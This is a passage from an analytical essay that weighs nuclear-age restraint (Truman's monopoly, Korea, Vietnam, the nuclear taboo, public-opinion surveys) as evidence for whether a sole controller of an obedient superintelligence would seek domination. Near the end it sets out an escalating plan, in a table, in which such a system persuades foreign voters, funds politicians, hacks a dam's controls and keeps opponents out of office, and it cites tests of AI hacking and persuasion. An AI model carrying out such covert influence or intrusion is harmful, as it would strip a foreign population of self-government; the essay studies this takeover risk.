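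Secretary of State James Byrnes reportedly told the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, at that meeting that he would "pull an atomic bomb out of my hip pocket" if the stalling continued. Battle takes this as typical of a "wild west" mentality in the administration. Other accounts describe it as banter at a reception, and it failed as both a joke and a threat. Holloway finds that Truman never explicitly threatened the Soviet Union with atomic attack. Truman came closest in July 1948, when he sent B-29s to Europe during the Berlin crisis to signal American resolve, but the aircraft had not been modified to carry atomic bombs.

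There is better evidence that the monopoly made Stalin careful. *The Soviet Union versus the United States* lists the places where he backed down or held back:

- He dropped his request for an occupation zone in Japan.
- He withdrew his troops from Iran.
- He let his demands on Turkey lapse.
- He restrained the communist parties of France and Italy until 1947.

During the Berlin blockade, Stalin let Western aircraft supply the city. Soviet officials even kept helping to manage the air routes, although jamming the radars might have crippled the airlift without a shot being fired. He eventually lifted the blockade without getting what he wanted. After the Soviet atomic test, he said that a delay of a year or so might have led to the bomb being "tested" on the Soviet Union.

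The same chapter concedes that there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders discussed the bomb when they made decisions about Berlin. Stalin had other reasons to avoid a war with the United States, whose economy was almost three times the size of the Soviet economy even in 1949. The CIA estimate also counts against the view that the monopoly was a powerful restraint, since it found no visible change in Soviet policy after the test. But Stalin had only a handful of bombs at first, so he had little reason to become bolder right away.

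The monopoly probably helped the United States deter the Soviet Union but did much less to compel it. A sole controller of an obedient superintelligence would have less use for threats, because it could often bring about the change it wanted directly.

### Why the Americans held back

The shortage of bombs is the most obvious explanation for why the United States did not use its monopoly to dominate the world, and until 1948 it may be enough. An attack with nine or thirteen bombs, delivered by inaccurate crews to poorly mapped cities, would have started a world war without ending it. The explanation is weaker for 1949, and it does not account for why there were so few bombs. Technical trouble at the reactor that made plutonium was part of the reason, but Truman also capped military budgets at about half of what the services had asked for. A government intent on dominating the world would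 probably have treated the shortage as an emergency from the start, so the small stockpile suggests modest ambitions.

The next explanation, a very strong one, is that the Red Army gave the Soviet Union a form of deterrence despite the American atomic monopoly. The Red Army had about 175 divisions, while the West could muster about ten in Europe in March 1949. American planners expected it to overrun most of continental Europe in two to six months, after which the United States would have had to fight its way back, as in 1944. In terms of the earlier condition for a first strike, the chance of disarming the Soviet Union was close to zero even if every bomb reached its target, and the resulting loss would have included Western Europe.

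People were also tired of war. The air force shrank from 230 groups to 55 by 1947, and voters in the Western democracies wanted an end to rationing and high military spending. Truman probably could not have persuaded them to support a new world war against a recent ally. A participant in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* guesses that killing millions of people in something other than self-defence would have been politically unacceptable. This seems right, but Truman needed public support, so the point applies less to someone who controls an obedient superintelligence and does not need that support.

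Truman's scruples about the bomb are easier to document than their effect. In July 1948, with Berlin under blockade, his defence officials asked him to put the bombs in military hands. Lilienthal, by then head of the civilian agency that held them, wrote in his diary that Truman refused, saying "this isn't a military weapon" and that it was used to wipe out women, children and unarmed people. Two months later Truman approved a policy requiring the country to be ready to use atomic weapons in war. The defence secretary, James Forrestal, recalled him saying that he prayed he would never have to make such a decision again, but that nobody should doubt he would make it if necessary.

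Both accounts are second-hand, but they are reasonably consistent. Truman hated the weapon but was ready to use it in a war that someone else had started. Neither conversation shows what he would have done if he had expected a first strike to bring an easy victory.

A mistaken belief that the Americans had more time probably does not explain much of Truman's restraint, although some people suspect it does. In a December 1947 memorandum, which People's World quotes, the CIA doubted that the Soviet Union could produce a bomb before 1953 and was almost certain that it could not do so before 1951. A leader who believed this could put off a hard decision with little risk. But if the misjudged deadline had been the main thing holding Truman back, the news of the Soviet test in 1949 should have made him consider an immediate strike. The Soviet Union did not have enough plutonium for a third bomb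 until the end of that December, while the Americans had 170 bombs. Truman approved work on the hydrogen bomb instead of considering a strike.

The Red Army and the small size of the American stockpile seem to have been the strongest restraints, because either would have held back even a president without scruples. Moral scruples and public opinion probably kept preventive war from becoming a serious option in the White House even as the stockpile grew, but nobody can measure their influence separately.

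### Whether the United States had a decisive advantage

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom uses the monopoly to ask whether an organisation that could take over the world would do so. According to Dialogue Review, he thinks the United States had a chance to create a singleton, either by building up its arsenal and threatening or carrying out a first strike, or by using its position to set up a world government. He gives three main reasons why human organisations might pass up such a chance.

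Risk aversion can lead a government to refuse a gamble for more power, just as few people would stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it. Suppose a government values its present position at 100 and twice as much power at only 130, because the added power matters less to it than the power it already has. An even chance of doubling its power or losing everything is then worth 65 to it, so it refuses. An agent that valued power in proportion to the amount it held would value the same gamble at 100, equal to its present position, and would accept if the odds were slightly better than even.

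Another reason is the difficulty of internal coordination. A takeover needs a coalition, and its members have to worry that a faction will turn on the rest during the campaign or after it. The last reason is that a takeover would have taken money and lives, and would have troubled people's consciences. Bombing 20 Soviet cities would have been an atrocity, and many Americans would have seen it as one.

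Bostrom argues that these reasons might not restrain an artificial system acting for itself. A human in command of an obedient superintelligence might still be risk-averse, but the system could lower the risk, and it would not split into factions. Dialogue Review also imagines a country that could disarm all the others at the flick of a switch, without killing anyone or damaging anything. A controller who shared Truman's scruples about killing women and children might be willing to do that.

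The United States can't have declined to use a decisive strategic advantage if it never had one. Readers debated whether it did in *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace 2014), a later session of the reading group on Bostrom's book. One thought that America might have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities with the few weapons it had and quickly making more. Another answered that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and would probably have responded to the loss of a few cities by taking the rest of Europe. In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, a participant suggests that the United States probably did have the advantage and could have stopped the Soviet Union from building a bomb, but asks to hear from someone who knows the history better.

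The Harmon report mostly supports the sceptics. It estimated that a perfect attack in 1949 would kill at most 2.7 million people, about a tenth of Soviet deaths in the war against Germany, and that the Soviet government would survive. An attack in 1946 would have been far weaker. A more careful version of Bostrom's claim is that the United States could have sought a decisive advantage by building bombs as fast as possible and using them before the Soviet Union had many of its own. This would have taken years of effort and a terrible war, with no certainty of winning.

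We can therefore infer little from Truman's restraint after Nagasaki about what he would have done with real freedom of action. A ruthless but sensible president would probably have held back too, so the case would barely change the two-type calculation. The stronger evidence is that his government let its forces shrink and was slow to build up its arsenal when it might have tried to secure permanent dominance. That counts against the idea that any leader with a lead will press it to the end. But this evidence comes from one government, answerable to voters who wanted their soldiers home. Domination would also have required another world war, so Truman never had to decide whether to disarm the Soviet Union when he could have done it easily and without bloodshed.

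## Nuclear powers facing opponents that could not retaliate in kind

Nuclear powers have fought several wars against opponents without nuclear weapons and lost some of them without using the bomb. These wars are the strongest evidence that leaders hold back for reasons other than mutual deterrence. They are also a better test than the years of American monopoly, because a shortage of bombs explains little of the restraint after about 1953.

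*The Nuclear Taboo* (Tannenwald, 1999) argues that fear of retaliation can't explain why nuclear powers held back against opponents without nuclear weapons. That fear also doesn't explain why countries without nuclear weapons keep attacking countries that have them, as Argentina did in 1982 and Iraq did in 1991. The leaders who ordered those attacks presumably thought a nuclear reply was unlikely.

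None of the opponents below could retaliate in kind, but some had an ally that could.

| War | Nuclear power | Opponent | Opponent's nuclear-armed backers | Result for the nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1950–53 | United States | North Korea and China | Soviet Union | Stalemate |
| Vietnam, 1965–73 | United States | North Vietnam | Soviet Union and China | Withdrawal, then its ally's defeat |
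| Afghanistan, 1979–89 | Soviet Union | Afghan rebels | United States (arms, no promise of defence) | Withdrawal |
| Falklands, 1982 | Britain | Argentina | None | Victory |
| Persian Gulf, 1991 | United States | Iraq | None | Victory |
| Ukraine, from 2022 | Russia | Ukraine | United States, Britain and France (arms, no promise of defence) | Major retreats in 2022 |

Britain fought Argentina in 1982 and the United States fought Iraq in 1991. Neither opponent had a nuclear-armed backer, but Britain and the United States won with conventional weapons and had little reason to consider nuclear ones. In Korea and Vietnam, where the United States did badly, a nuclear strike risked war with the enemy's nuclear-armed ally. Afghanistan is perhaps the clearest case of a nuclear power accepting defeat when it could have used nuclear weapons without nuclear retaliation, since the Soviet Union withdrew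 and nobody had promised to defend the rebels. But guerrillas scattered over mountains are poor nuclear targets, and defeat did not endanger the Soviet homeland. Russian leaders have repeatedly hinted at using nuclear weapons over the war in Ukraine, but they did not do so even when their army retreated from Kharkiv and Kherson. American officials had warned them of catastrophic consequences, so they also had reason to fear some kind of retaliation.

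### Korea

When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the United States had nearly 300 atomic bombs (Dingman, 1988, *Atomic Diplomacy during the Korean War*). The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb ten months earlier, but could reach American territory only by sending bombers on one-way flights or smuggling bombs into harbours aboard merchant ships. At his first wartime meeting, President Truman asked whether American planes could destroy Soviet bases near Korea. The head of the air force said it would take atomic bombs. Truman ordered plans for an atomic attack in case the Soviet Union joined the war, and nobody present objected.

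In November 1950, after Chinese troops entered Korea in large numbers, Truman told reporters that the use of atomic weapons had always been under consideration. The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington in alarm. The Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed using the bomb except to cover an evacuation or prevent a major disaster. According to Tannenwald, their reasons were mainly practical. They wanted to save the small stockpile for Europe, saw few useful targets in Korea, and feared that an indecisive strike would make the bomb less frightening elsewhere. Diplomats worried more about opinion abroad, and one wrote that the bomb had "the status of a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning".

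Truman went furthest in April 1951, when he feared a Soviet air attack on American forces. He gave the air force nine complete atomic bombs and sent bombers across the Pacific. Dingman thinks he also wanted the Joint Chiefs' support for dismissing General Douglas MacArthur, the commander in Korea. MacArthur's successor received qualified authority to launch atomic strikes if a major air attack came from outside Korea. No such attack came, and the bombs were returned to the United States in late June.

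Truman's scruples also seem to have mattered. Dean Rusk, then a senior diplomat, remembered a proposal to destroy a dam on the Yalu River. The largest American conventional bomb had left only a small scar on the dam, so destroying it would have required a nuclear weapon, and Truman refused. Truman later recalled that he could not bring himself to order the slaughter of 25 million people in China's cities. Both men were speaking from memory, after restraint had become respectable, but their accounts agree with what Truman told his officials in 1948.

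Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in January 1953, had over a thousand warheads and fewer qualms about using them. In private meetings he called atomic weapons "simply another weapon in our arsenal" and suggested a target area in Korea. He and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that they somehow had to destroy the "tabu" on using them. Dulles conceded that world opinion made it impossible to use the bomb for the time being. The two men were talking to their own advisers, so they were not bluffing the enemy. Their remarks are good evidence that a taboo existed but little evidence that leaders are trustworthy, because both men regarded the taboo as an obstacle.

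In May 1953 Eisenhower's National Security Council approved a contingency plan for attacking China. American forces would use mustard gas to drive Chinese soldiers out of their dug-in positions and then hit them with atomic weapons. The two sides signed an armistice in July, before anyone had to decide whether to carry out the plan. Tannenwald credits the nuclear taboo with buying time, and thinks Eisenhower and Dulles worried about the taboo far more than about Soviet retaliation. Dingman's account makes the plan look less serious, since it needed a year of preparation and Eisenhower raised the danger that the Soviet Union would attack Japan in response. If he took that danger seriously, nuclear deterrence played a part in Korea even though neither North Korea nor China had the bomb.

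### Vietnam

By the 1960s the United States had thousands of warheads, and North Vietnam had ports, bridges, railways and airfields that would have made suitable targets. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, later wrote that nuclear strikes on these targets might have killed fewer people than the war did. He also said fear of Soviet or Chinese nuclear retaliation played very little part in the decision not to use nuclear weapons. American leaders did fear that China's army would join the war, as it had in Korea. They thought defeating that army might require nuclear weapons, and that using them could bring in the Soviet Union.

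Several officials had moral objections. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said he had privately advised both presidents never to use nuclear weapons first and that they had agreed, although American policy in Europe depended on threatening to do so. He later insisted that world opinion had nothing to do with it. Tannenwald finds this implausible, given how much public opinion influenced the rest of the war.

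The experience of Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist, is harder to explain without a taboo. In 1965 he described to State Department planners hypothetical weapons that would use a nuclear explosion to propel metal projectiles or conventional explosives at the enemy. The target would suffer only conventional damage, and in one version the nuclear explosion would take place inside the United States. The planners unanimously opposed the idea, and Cohen concluded that they objected to setting off a nuclear explosive in anger, whatever it did and wherever it happened.

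Other people doubted that nuclear weapons would work. The physicist Freeman Dyson heard a senior Pentagon official suggest using a nuclear weapon occasionally to keep the enemy guessing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Bad Idea in Vietnam, an Even Worse Idea Today*. Dyson and three other scientists were appalled and wrote a secret study of what would happen. Dyson, Gomer and colleagues (1967), in *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*, deliberately left moral judgements aside and considered only strikes on military targets. They found several problems:

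- War games had assumed about 100 enemy casualties per strike. Soldiers moving in small groups under forest cover would rarely offer such a target.
- Nuclear blasts could block forest trails with fallen trees, but a determined enemy could reopen most of them in a month or two, and a tree can only be blown down once.
- One nuclear weapon would replace about 12 bombing sorties, so an all-nuclear version of the air campaign against supply lines would need about 3,000 weapons a year.
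- American forces were crowded into 14 main bases. If the Soviet Union gave the guerrillas about 100 small nuclear weapons, a coordinated attack could practically destroy the American ability to fight in Vietnam.

The scientists also warned that an American first strike would encourage guerrillas everywhere to seek nuclear weapons. Their study is strong evidence against the weapons' military usefulness, though they were appalled by the idea of using them, which may have biased their judgment. The study also did little to stop military planning. *How Close Did the United States Actually Get to Using Nuclear Weapons* (Milonopoulos, 2018) describes how commanders in the Pacific prepared a nuclear plan called Fracture Jaw in early 1968, when they feared losing the besieged base at Khe Sanh. President Johnson had not asked for the plan and seems not to have known how advanced it was. He was furious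 when rumours reached the press, and the commanders stopped work on 12 February.

Some newspapers reported the episode in 2018 as a newly discovered brush with nuclear war. A historian writing for the History News Network objected that these accounts were wrong or misleading on several points and that the story had been in print for decades. The admiral in charge had called nuclear use a very remote possibility. Still, Johnson's anger suggests an aversion to nuclear use, or at least a strong wish not to be asked about it.

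President Nixon was more willing to consider using nuclear weapons. *Nixon White House Considered Nuclear Options Against North Vietnam, Declassified Documents Reveal* (Burr and Kimball, 2006) describes Duck Hook, a 1969 plan for a sudden and brutal attack on North Vietnam. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told the planners he refused to believe that "a little fourth-rate power" had no breaking point. One planning document included the question of whether the United States should be prepared to use nuclear weapons. Nixon cancelled the operation in early October because his cabinet secretaries opposed it, he doubted that public support would last, and large antiwar demonstrations were coming.

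In 1972 Nixon again suggested using a nuclear bomb, as an alternative to bombing North Vietnam's dikes. He assumed it would kill fewer civilians. Kissinger and others had reservations, and Nixon gave up the idea.

### A taboo, a tradition or a useless weapon

Scholars have offered three main explanations for this record, and each makes a different prediction about when leaders would stop holding back.

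- Tannenwald's explanation is a moral taboo. Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, defines it as a de facto prohibition on first use, and locates it in people's beliefs about what is wrong, since non-use alone could have other causes. It has a bright line: even the smallest nuclear weapon is on the forbidden side. Leaders who have absorbed the taboo should refuse a small, effective strike that kills few civilians, and should dislike even discussing one.
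- T. V. Paul, in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), emphasises reputation and precedent, as does Scott Sagan. A leader who breaks the tradition may lose allies, encourage other countries to get the bomb, and make it easier for someone to use one against his or her own country later. Leaders should therefore argue about consequences, and hold back less when the stakes are very high or the precedent seems harmless.
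- The last explanation is that nuclear weapons were not useful enough in these wars. Leaders should then use them once they have a good target that conventional weapons can't destroy.

Cohen's planners and Truman's refusal to bomb the dam fit the taboo best. Eisenhower and Nixon fit Paul's account better, because they worried about how other people would react. The Joint Chiefs in 1950 and Dyson's group gave military reasons, but these are not entirely separate from the moral ones. Tannenwald points out that officers who favoured nuclear use in Korea tended to see suitable targets, while those who opposed it tended to see none. Truman's dislike of the bomb had also slowed preparations for using it on the battlefield, which later made such use look impractical.

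*Containing the Atom* (Pauly 2010) argues that both the taboo and the prudent tradition are needed to explain non-use. That seems right, and it is consistent with Tannenwald, who calls the taboo a necessary part of the explanation but does not say that it explains most cases. Judging from the documents, prudence about reputation and precedent probably restrained presidents more than the taboo did, at least those who would have liked to use the weapon.

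The nuclear taboo came largely from outside the governments it restrained. Tannenwald traces it to antinuclear campaigners, the United Nations and countries without nuclear weapons, and finds that American officials resisted it for years. Eisenhower had to take it into account because he needed allies and voters, but someone with sole control of a superintelligence might not need either.

### What the public would approve

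If ordinary people had deeply absorbed a taboo against nuclear weapons, they should reject nuclear strikes even when these work better than the alternatives. Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested this in *Atomic Aversion* (2013). They told a sample of Americans that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb at a site in Syria, and that the United States could destroy the site with conventional or nuclear missiles. Either attack would kill about 1,000 civilians. The nuclear attack had a 90% chance of success in every group, while the conventional attack's chance varied between groups.

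When the nuclear and conventional strikes each had a 90% chance of success, about 19% of people preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike's chance fell to 45%, just over half did. Many of those who still objected cited the danger of setting a precedent, which fits Paul's explanation better than Tannenwald's.

*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) recreated the choice of 1945 in a survey of Americans. In its scenario, Iran attacks an American warship, the United States invades, and the war stalls. The president can march on Tehran at a cost of about 20,000 American soldiers' lives, or drop a nuclear bomb on the city of Mashhad to shock Iran into surrendering. About 56% of respondents preferred the bombing when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 48% did when it would kill two million. Whichever death toll they had read, about 59% said they would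 approve if the president ordered the strike.

Later work qualifies these results but does not overturn them. Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino (*Kettles of Hawks*, 2022) ran similar experiments in the United States, Britain, France and Israel, and found many people in each country who would choose the nuclear option when it was more effective. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery (*The Stopping Power of Norms*, 2020) repeated part of the Iran experiment and found less support for nuclear use when they prompted people to think about law and ethics. Their finding is relevant because a president would normally hear from lawyers and horrified allies before giving the order.

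Survey respondents also bear no responsibility for the result. Pauly's later study, *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), comes closer to real leaders. He read the records of 26 war games played by American officials and other experts, and found that the players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons even against opponents who had none. These were still games, and the players came from a narrow group of people who had worked on nuclear war professionally. But if elites are more cautious than voters, restraint may depend heavily on who holds office and whom they consult.

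### Whether nuclear threats work

Leaders also tried to benefit from nuclear weapons without using them. Dulles claimed in 1956 that a nuclear warning to China had ended the Korean War. Dingman finds little support for this, because Dulles spoke mildly to India's prime minister, whom he expected to pass the message on, and China had already shown interest in a settlement. Truman's bomber flights of 1951 were more threatening, but it isn't clear that Chinese leaders knew about them.

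Nixon thought the Korean threat had worked and tried to repeat it. In October 1969 he put American nuclear forces on a secret worldwide alert to frighten Moscow and Hanoi. Neither gave way, though Burr and Kimball note that China went on alert. In a 1972 memorandum published by the National Security Archive (2023), Kissinger described Nixon's approach as convincing opponents that the Americans were possibly "crazy" and could escalate well beyond what they had done so far. Hanoi's negotiator, Le Duc Tho, told Kissinger that year that his side sometimes expected atomic bombs and would fight on regardless.

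Statistical studies disagree about whether these failures are typical. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), examined about 210 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001. Threats from nuclear states succeeded about 20% of the time, and threats from other states about 32%. They argue that nuclear weapons are bad at seizing territory and that using them would damage the user's own interests, so targets doubt that the threat is serious.

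Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal reached a more favourable conclusion in *Winning with the Bomb* (2009). They used a dataset of international crises instead, and found that nuclear states were more likely to prevail against opponents without nuclear weapons. Matthew Kroenig's *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013) covered only crises between nuclear states. The side with the larger arsenal got what it wanted in about 54% of cases, and the side with the smaller one in about 15%. But the 52 cases came from only 20 crises, and they provide little evidence about opponents without nuclear weapons.

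The disagreement is partly about what counts as success. A state can win a crisis by defending what it already has or by fighting with conventional forces, and neither shows that a nuclear threat changed the opponent's mind. Sechser and Fuhrmann's measure is closer to compellence for that reason, but it leaves out weak states that give in before anyone threatens them. Nuclear states may also make bigger demands. The safest reading is that nuclear weapons add little to explicit threats against weaker opponents, while their influence when no explicit threat is made is hard to measure.

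If a nuclear bomb is a poor tool for getting concessions, a leader gives up less by leaving it unused, so self-interest explains more of why nuclear powers have held back against opponents that could not retaliate in kind.

### How narrow the restraint was

Leaders who refused to use nuclear weapons were still willing to kill on a similar scale. The United States dropped conventional bombs on Vietnam with the explosive power of dozens of Hiroshima bombs, and Le Duc Tho put the figure at 600. Tannenwald suggests that the nuclear taboo may have made this easier by focusing moral attention on one kind of weapon and shielding the others from criticism. The Iran experiment gives this some support. When Sagan and Valentino asked Americans about a conventional air raid that would also kill 100,000 civilians, about two thirds preferred it to the invasion, compared with 56% who preferred the nuclear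 strike. The difference suggests that respondents had a real aversion to nuclear weapons but a much weaker one to mass killing.

The earlier two-type calculation gives a rough estimate of how much an observer should learn from restraint in these wars. If a calculating leader would have held back 80% of the time, because a strike offered little benefit and carried a lot of risk, then seeing restraint raises the probability that the leader is scrupulous from 50% to about 56%. Under mutual deterrence, restraint raises it by only half a percentage point. The documents raise the probability further for Truman but lower it for Eisenhower and Nixon.

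The record supports the view that something besides fear of retaliation restrained presidents to some degree. But that restraint applied only to using nuclear weapons, an unmistakable act that killed people in a way the world had learned to find horrifying. The same presidents felt free to make threats, invade and bomb with conventional weapons. Someone in command of an obedient superintelligence could pursue the same aims without doing anything that looked like dropping a nuclear bomb, and these wars provide no evidence that a leader's aversion to nuclear weapons would extend to other methods.

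## A weapon that only destroys and a capability that can do almost anything

A nuclear weapon can destroy a place or frighten the people who live there, but is of little use for anything else. Schelling observed in his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005), that since Nagasaki governments have used nuclear weapons successfully only "for influence". No leader can use a bomb to collect taxes, run a hospital, win an argument or invent a vaccine. Bombing a neighbour also tends to destroy whatever the attacker wanted from it, such as its ports, factories and skilled workers.

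An obedient superintelligence could help with all of these tasks as well as with destruction. It could also work in small steps and without bloodshed, so its controller would face a long series of small temptations rather than one large one.

### One goal and two instruments

Suppose an upstream country is filling the reservoir behind a new dam, and farmers in the country downstream are losing their crops. The downstream president wants the upstream government to release more water.

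With a nuclear arsenal, the president could threaten an attack or carry one out. The upstream government would probably doubt a threat to start a nuclear war over irrigation. Bombing the dam would send a flood and radioactive debris down the river towards the farms the president hoped to save. Bombing the capital might leave nobody able to order the gates opened.

A president with an obedient superintelligence only has to ask for more water. The system could begin with methods that hardly anyone would object to, and go further if they didn't work:

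| Step | What the system does | What the president could say in defence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Designs crops that need less water and gives the seeds to both countries | Everyone gains |
| 2 | Drafts a water treaty on terms both governments can accept | Diplomats do this all the time |
| 3 | Argues for the treaty with millions of upstream voters, one conversation at a time | The arguments are true |
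| 4 | Advises and funds upstream politicians who support the treaty | Their opponents have rich backers too |
| 5 | Breaks into the dam's controls and opens the gates during a drought | People downstream would otherwise go hungry |
| 6 | Keeps politicians who would end the arrangement out of office | The water has to keep flowing |

The president could stop at any point, and the seeds and the treaty might be enough. Nobody dies at any step, but by the end a foreign leader is deciding who may govern the upstream country, even though it still has its cities, its flag and perhaps its elections.

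### What current systems can already do

The steps in the table require invention, persuasion and hacking. No current AI is superintelligent, but the leading models already have considerable skill in all three.

Mathematics is a fairly clean test of inventiveness because a proof is either right or wrong. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, according to OpenAI. It also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzles, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. AI has also found proofs that had eluded mathematicians. *Daniel Litt* (Li and Litt, 2026) discusses an AI's unaided solution to the Erdős unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Litt, a mathematician, thought that models still struggled to build theories and identify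 the right questions. The difficulty with questions would matter less to a sole controller, who could supply them.

The evidence on hacking comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy, whose builders reviewed the security of the design and did not deliberately leave a way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both models broke in without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). It was only in April that AISI reported the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network.

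AISI switched off the models' safeguards for these tests. No one was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start, so a well-guarded dam would be harder to break into. But an obedient superintelligence would be far more capable, and it would have no safeguards against its own controller.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four persuasion experiments with 6,923 people. In the main one, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did. Among people who initially opposed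 the proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34% for the groups of human persuaders.

In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, while talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

The AI seems to have won mainly by supplying more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had trained against it. The AI's influence on opinions also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after, typically, ten months. This would matter less to a controller who could repeat the conversations before every vote.

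Governing also requires information about what people are doing. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimated in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, March 2026) that existing models could examine a frame from each of America's 100 million security cameras every ten seconds for about $30 billion a year. He expected the price to fall tenfold each year. No government could hire enough people to examine that many images.

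### More occasions for use

Leaders rarely consider using nuclear weapons, and when they do, it is usually in a crisis or a war that is going badly. The weapons are irrelevant to most of what a government does, such as fighting epidemics, writing budgets and negotiating over trade. A superintelligence could help with all of these tasks, so whoever controlled it would have many more chances to misuse it.

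Suppose a leader has a 99% chance of resisting each temptation. After five temptations, the chance of at least one lapse is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. After 500, it is over 99%. This calculation exaggerates the problem because it treats each temptation as independent, and someone who has resisted a hundred probably has firm principles. Most lapses would also do much less harm than a nuclear strike. But one lapse can make the next easier, because once the system has broken into the dam's controls, the president can open the gates again with a single order.

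A government also gives up very little by never using its nuclear weapons, whereas a controller who never used a superintelligence might leave diseases uncured, and hardly anyone would admire that. Restraint would therefore have to mean using the system for some purposes and not others, day after day, with no simple rule to separate them.

### Why the nuclear line holds

The nuclear taboo has a simple rule, with no exception for small weapons. Schelling notes that by the end of Eisenhower's presidency engineers could make nuclear weapons less powerful than the largest conventional bombs. He writes that the taboo applied to these weapons too, although some military planners thought they should be exempt.

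Many defenders of the rule simply felt that nuclear weapons were different, and thought that anyone who had to ask why wouldn't understand the answer. Others argued that once armies had used a small nuclear weapon, there would be no natural stopping place before the large ones. They sometimes compared this to a recovering alcoholic who has to refuse even one drink. People opposed the neutron bomb, which kills with radiation while doing comparatively little damage to buildings, partly because it seemed more acceptable. They feared that leaders would be tempted to use it and would blur the "firebreak" between nuclear and conventional war.

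The rule even covered explosions for peaceful purposes. Engineers proposed digging harbours and canals with nuclear blasts, and in the 1970s some suggested generating clean electricity by setting off tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns. Schelling saw American experts dismiss the electricity scheme unanimously and without argument. As far as he could tell, they thought that even "good" thermonuclear explosions were bad and should stay that way.

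This strictness gave up little, since there are other ways to dig a canal. An equally strict rule for superintelligence would forbid the new seeds as well as the break-in at the dam, and so amount to giving up the technology. Anyone who wants the benefits has to allow some uses and forbid others, and there is no obvious place to draw the line. If a nuclear bomb fell on the dam, everyone would agree on when the president had used the weapon, but readers of the table could reasonably disagree about whether the misuse of the superintelligence began with the conversations, the campaign money or the break-in.

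Peaceful nuclear technology can also be separated from weapons work. Klyman and Piliero explain that a country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, and that the United States has cooperation arrangements with nearly 50 countries that rely on this. They find no similar "mode" that separates peaceful AI from harmful AI. A system that helps chemists synthesise new drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

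Perhaps people could agree on new lines. Schelling gives other examples of all-or-nothing limits, including the decision not to use poison gas on the battlefields of the Second World War. He also points out that the United States could send an ally $5 billion worth of fuel, ammunition and spare parts and still seem less involved than if it sent one company of infantry. The world might come to treat breaking into another country's infrastructure as crossing a line of this kind. Patel proposes something similar in Dwarkesh Podcast. He wants laws against specific destructive uses of AI and a norm against mass surveillance as strong as the one against nuclear war.

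Such rules would be worth having, but they depend on definitions, which governments stretch. Patel's own example is a 2001 law that allowed the American government to collect records "relevant" to an investigation. The National Security Agency, its electronic intelligence service, used the law to collect practically every phone record in the country, reasoning that some might be useful later. Schelling warns that leaders who dislike a limit may also weaken it on purpose, by breaking it when little is at stake so that it won't restrain them when they really want to cross it.

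The record of international agreements isn't encouraging either. *The Path of Most Resistance* (Dumbacher, 2025) compares technologies that do physical damage directly with information technologies. Governments have binding treaties on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but only non-binding measures on cyberattacks and no agreement on automation. Dumbacher thinks this is partly because the harms of information technologies are intangible and their uses are ambiguous and varied. The same would be true of most things a superintelligence did.

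A taboo also takes time to develop. In 1964 President Johnson spoke of "19 peril-filled years" in which no nation had used the bomb against another, and Schelling took him to mean that those years were an investment worth protecting. A superintelligence in daily use would never build up such a record of non-use.

### Ruling people for their own good

Killing millions of people is so obviously terrible that even a ruthless leader needs an excuse for it. Governing them well can look like a kindness, so a leader who sincerely refuses to kill them could still be eager to govern them.

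The earlier condition for a first strike, in which C stood for the leader's private reluctance to kill, shows how this could happen. A leader with C = 1,000 would never bomb anyone for a gain of 10. If the same leader had a bloodless method that was certain to work (p = 1) and troubled the conscience only slightly, so that C = 1, the gain would exceed C and the leader would go ahead. The leader's character is the same in both cases, so a scruple about killing can make someone look safe with power in general even though it applies to only one way of using it.

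Compassion might even make domination more likely. If the system could end a famine abroad by taking over an incompetent ministry, a controller who can't bear the thought of dead children will find it hard not to intervene, while one who cared nothing for foreigners might leave them alone.

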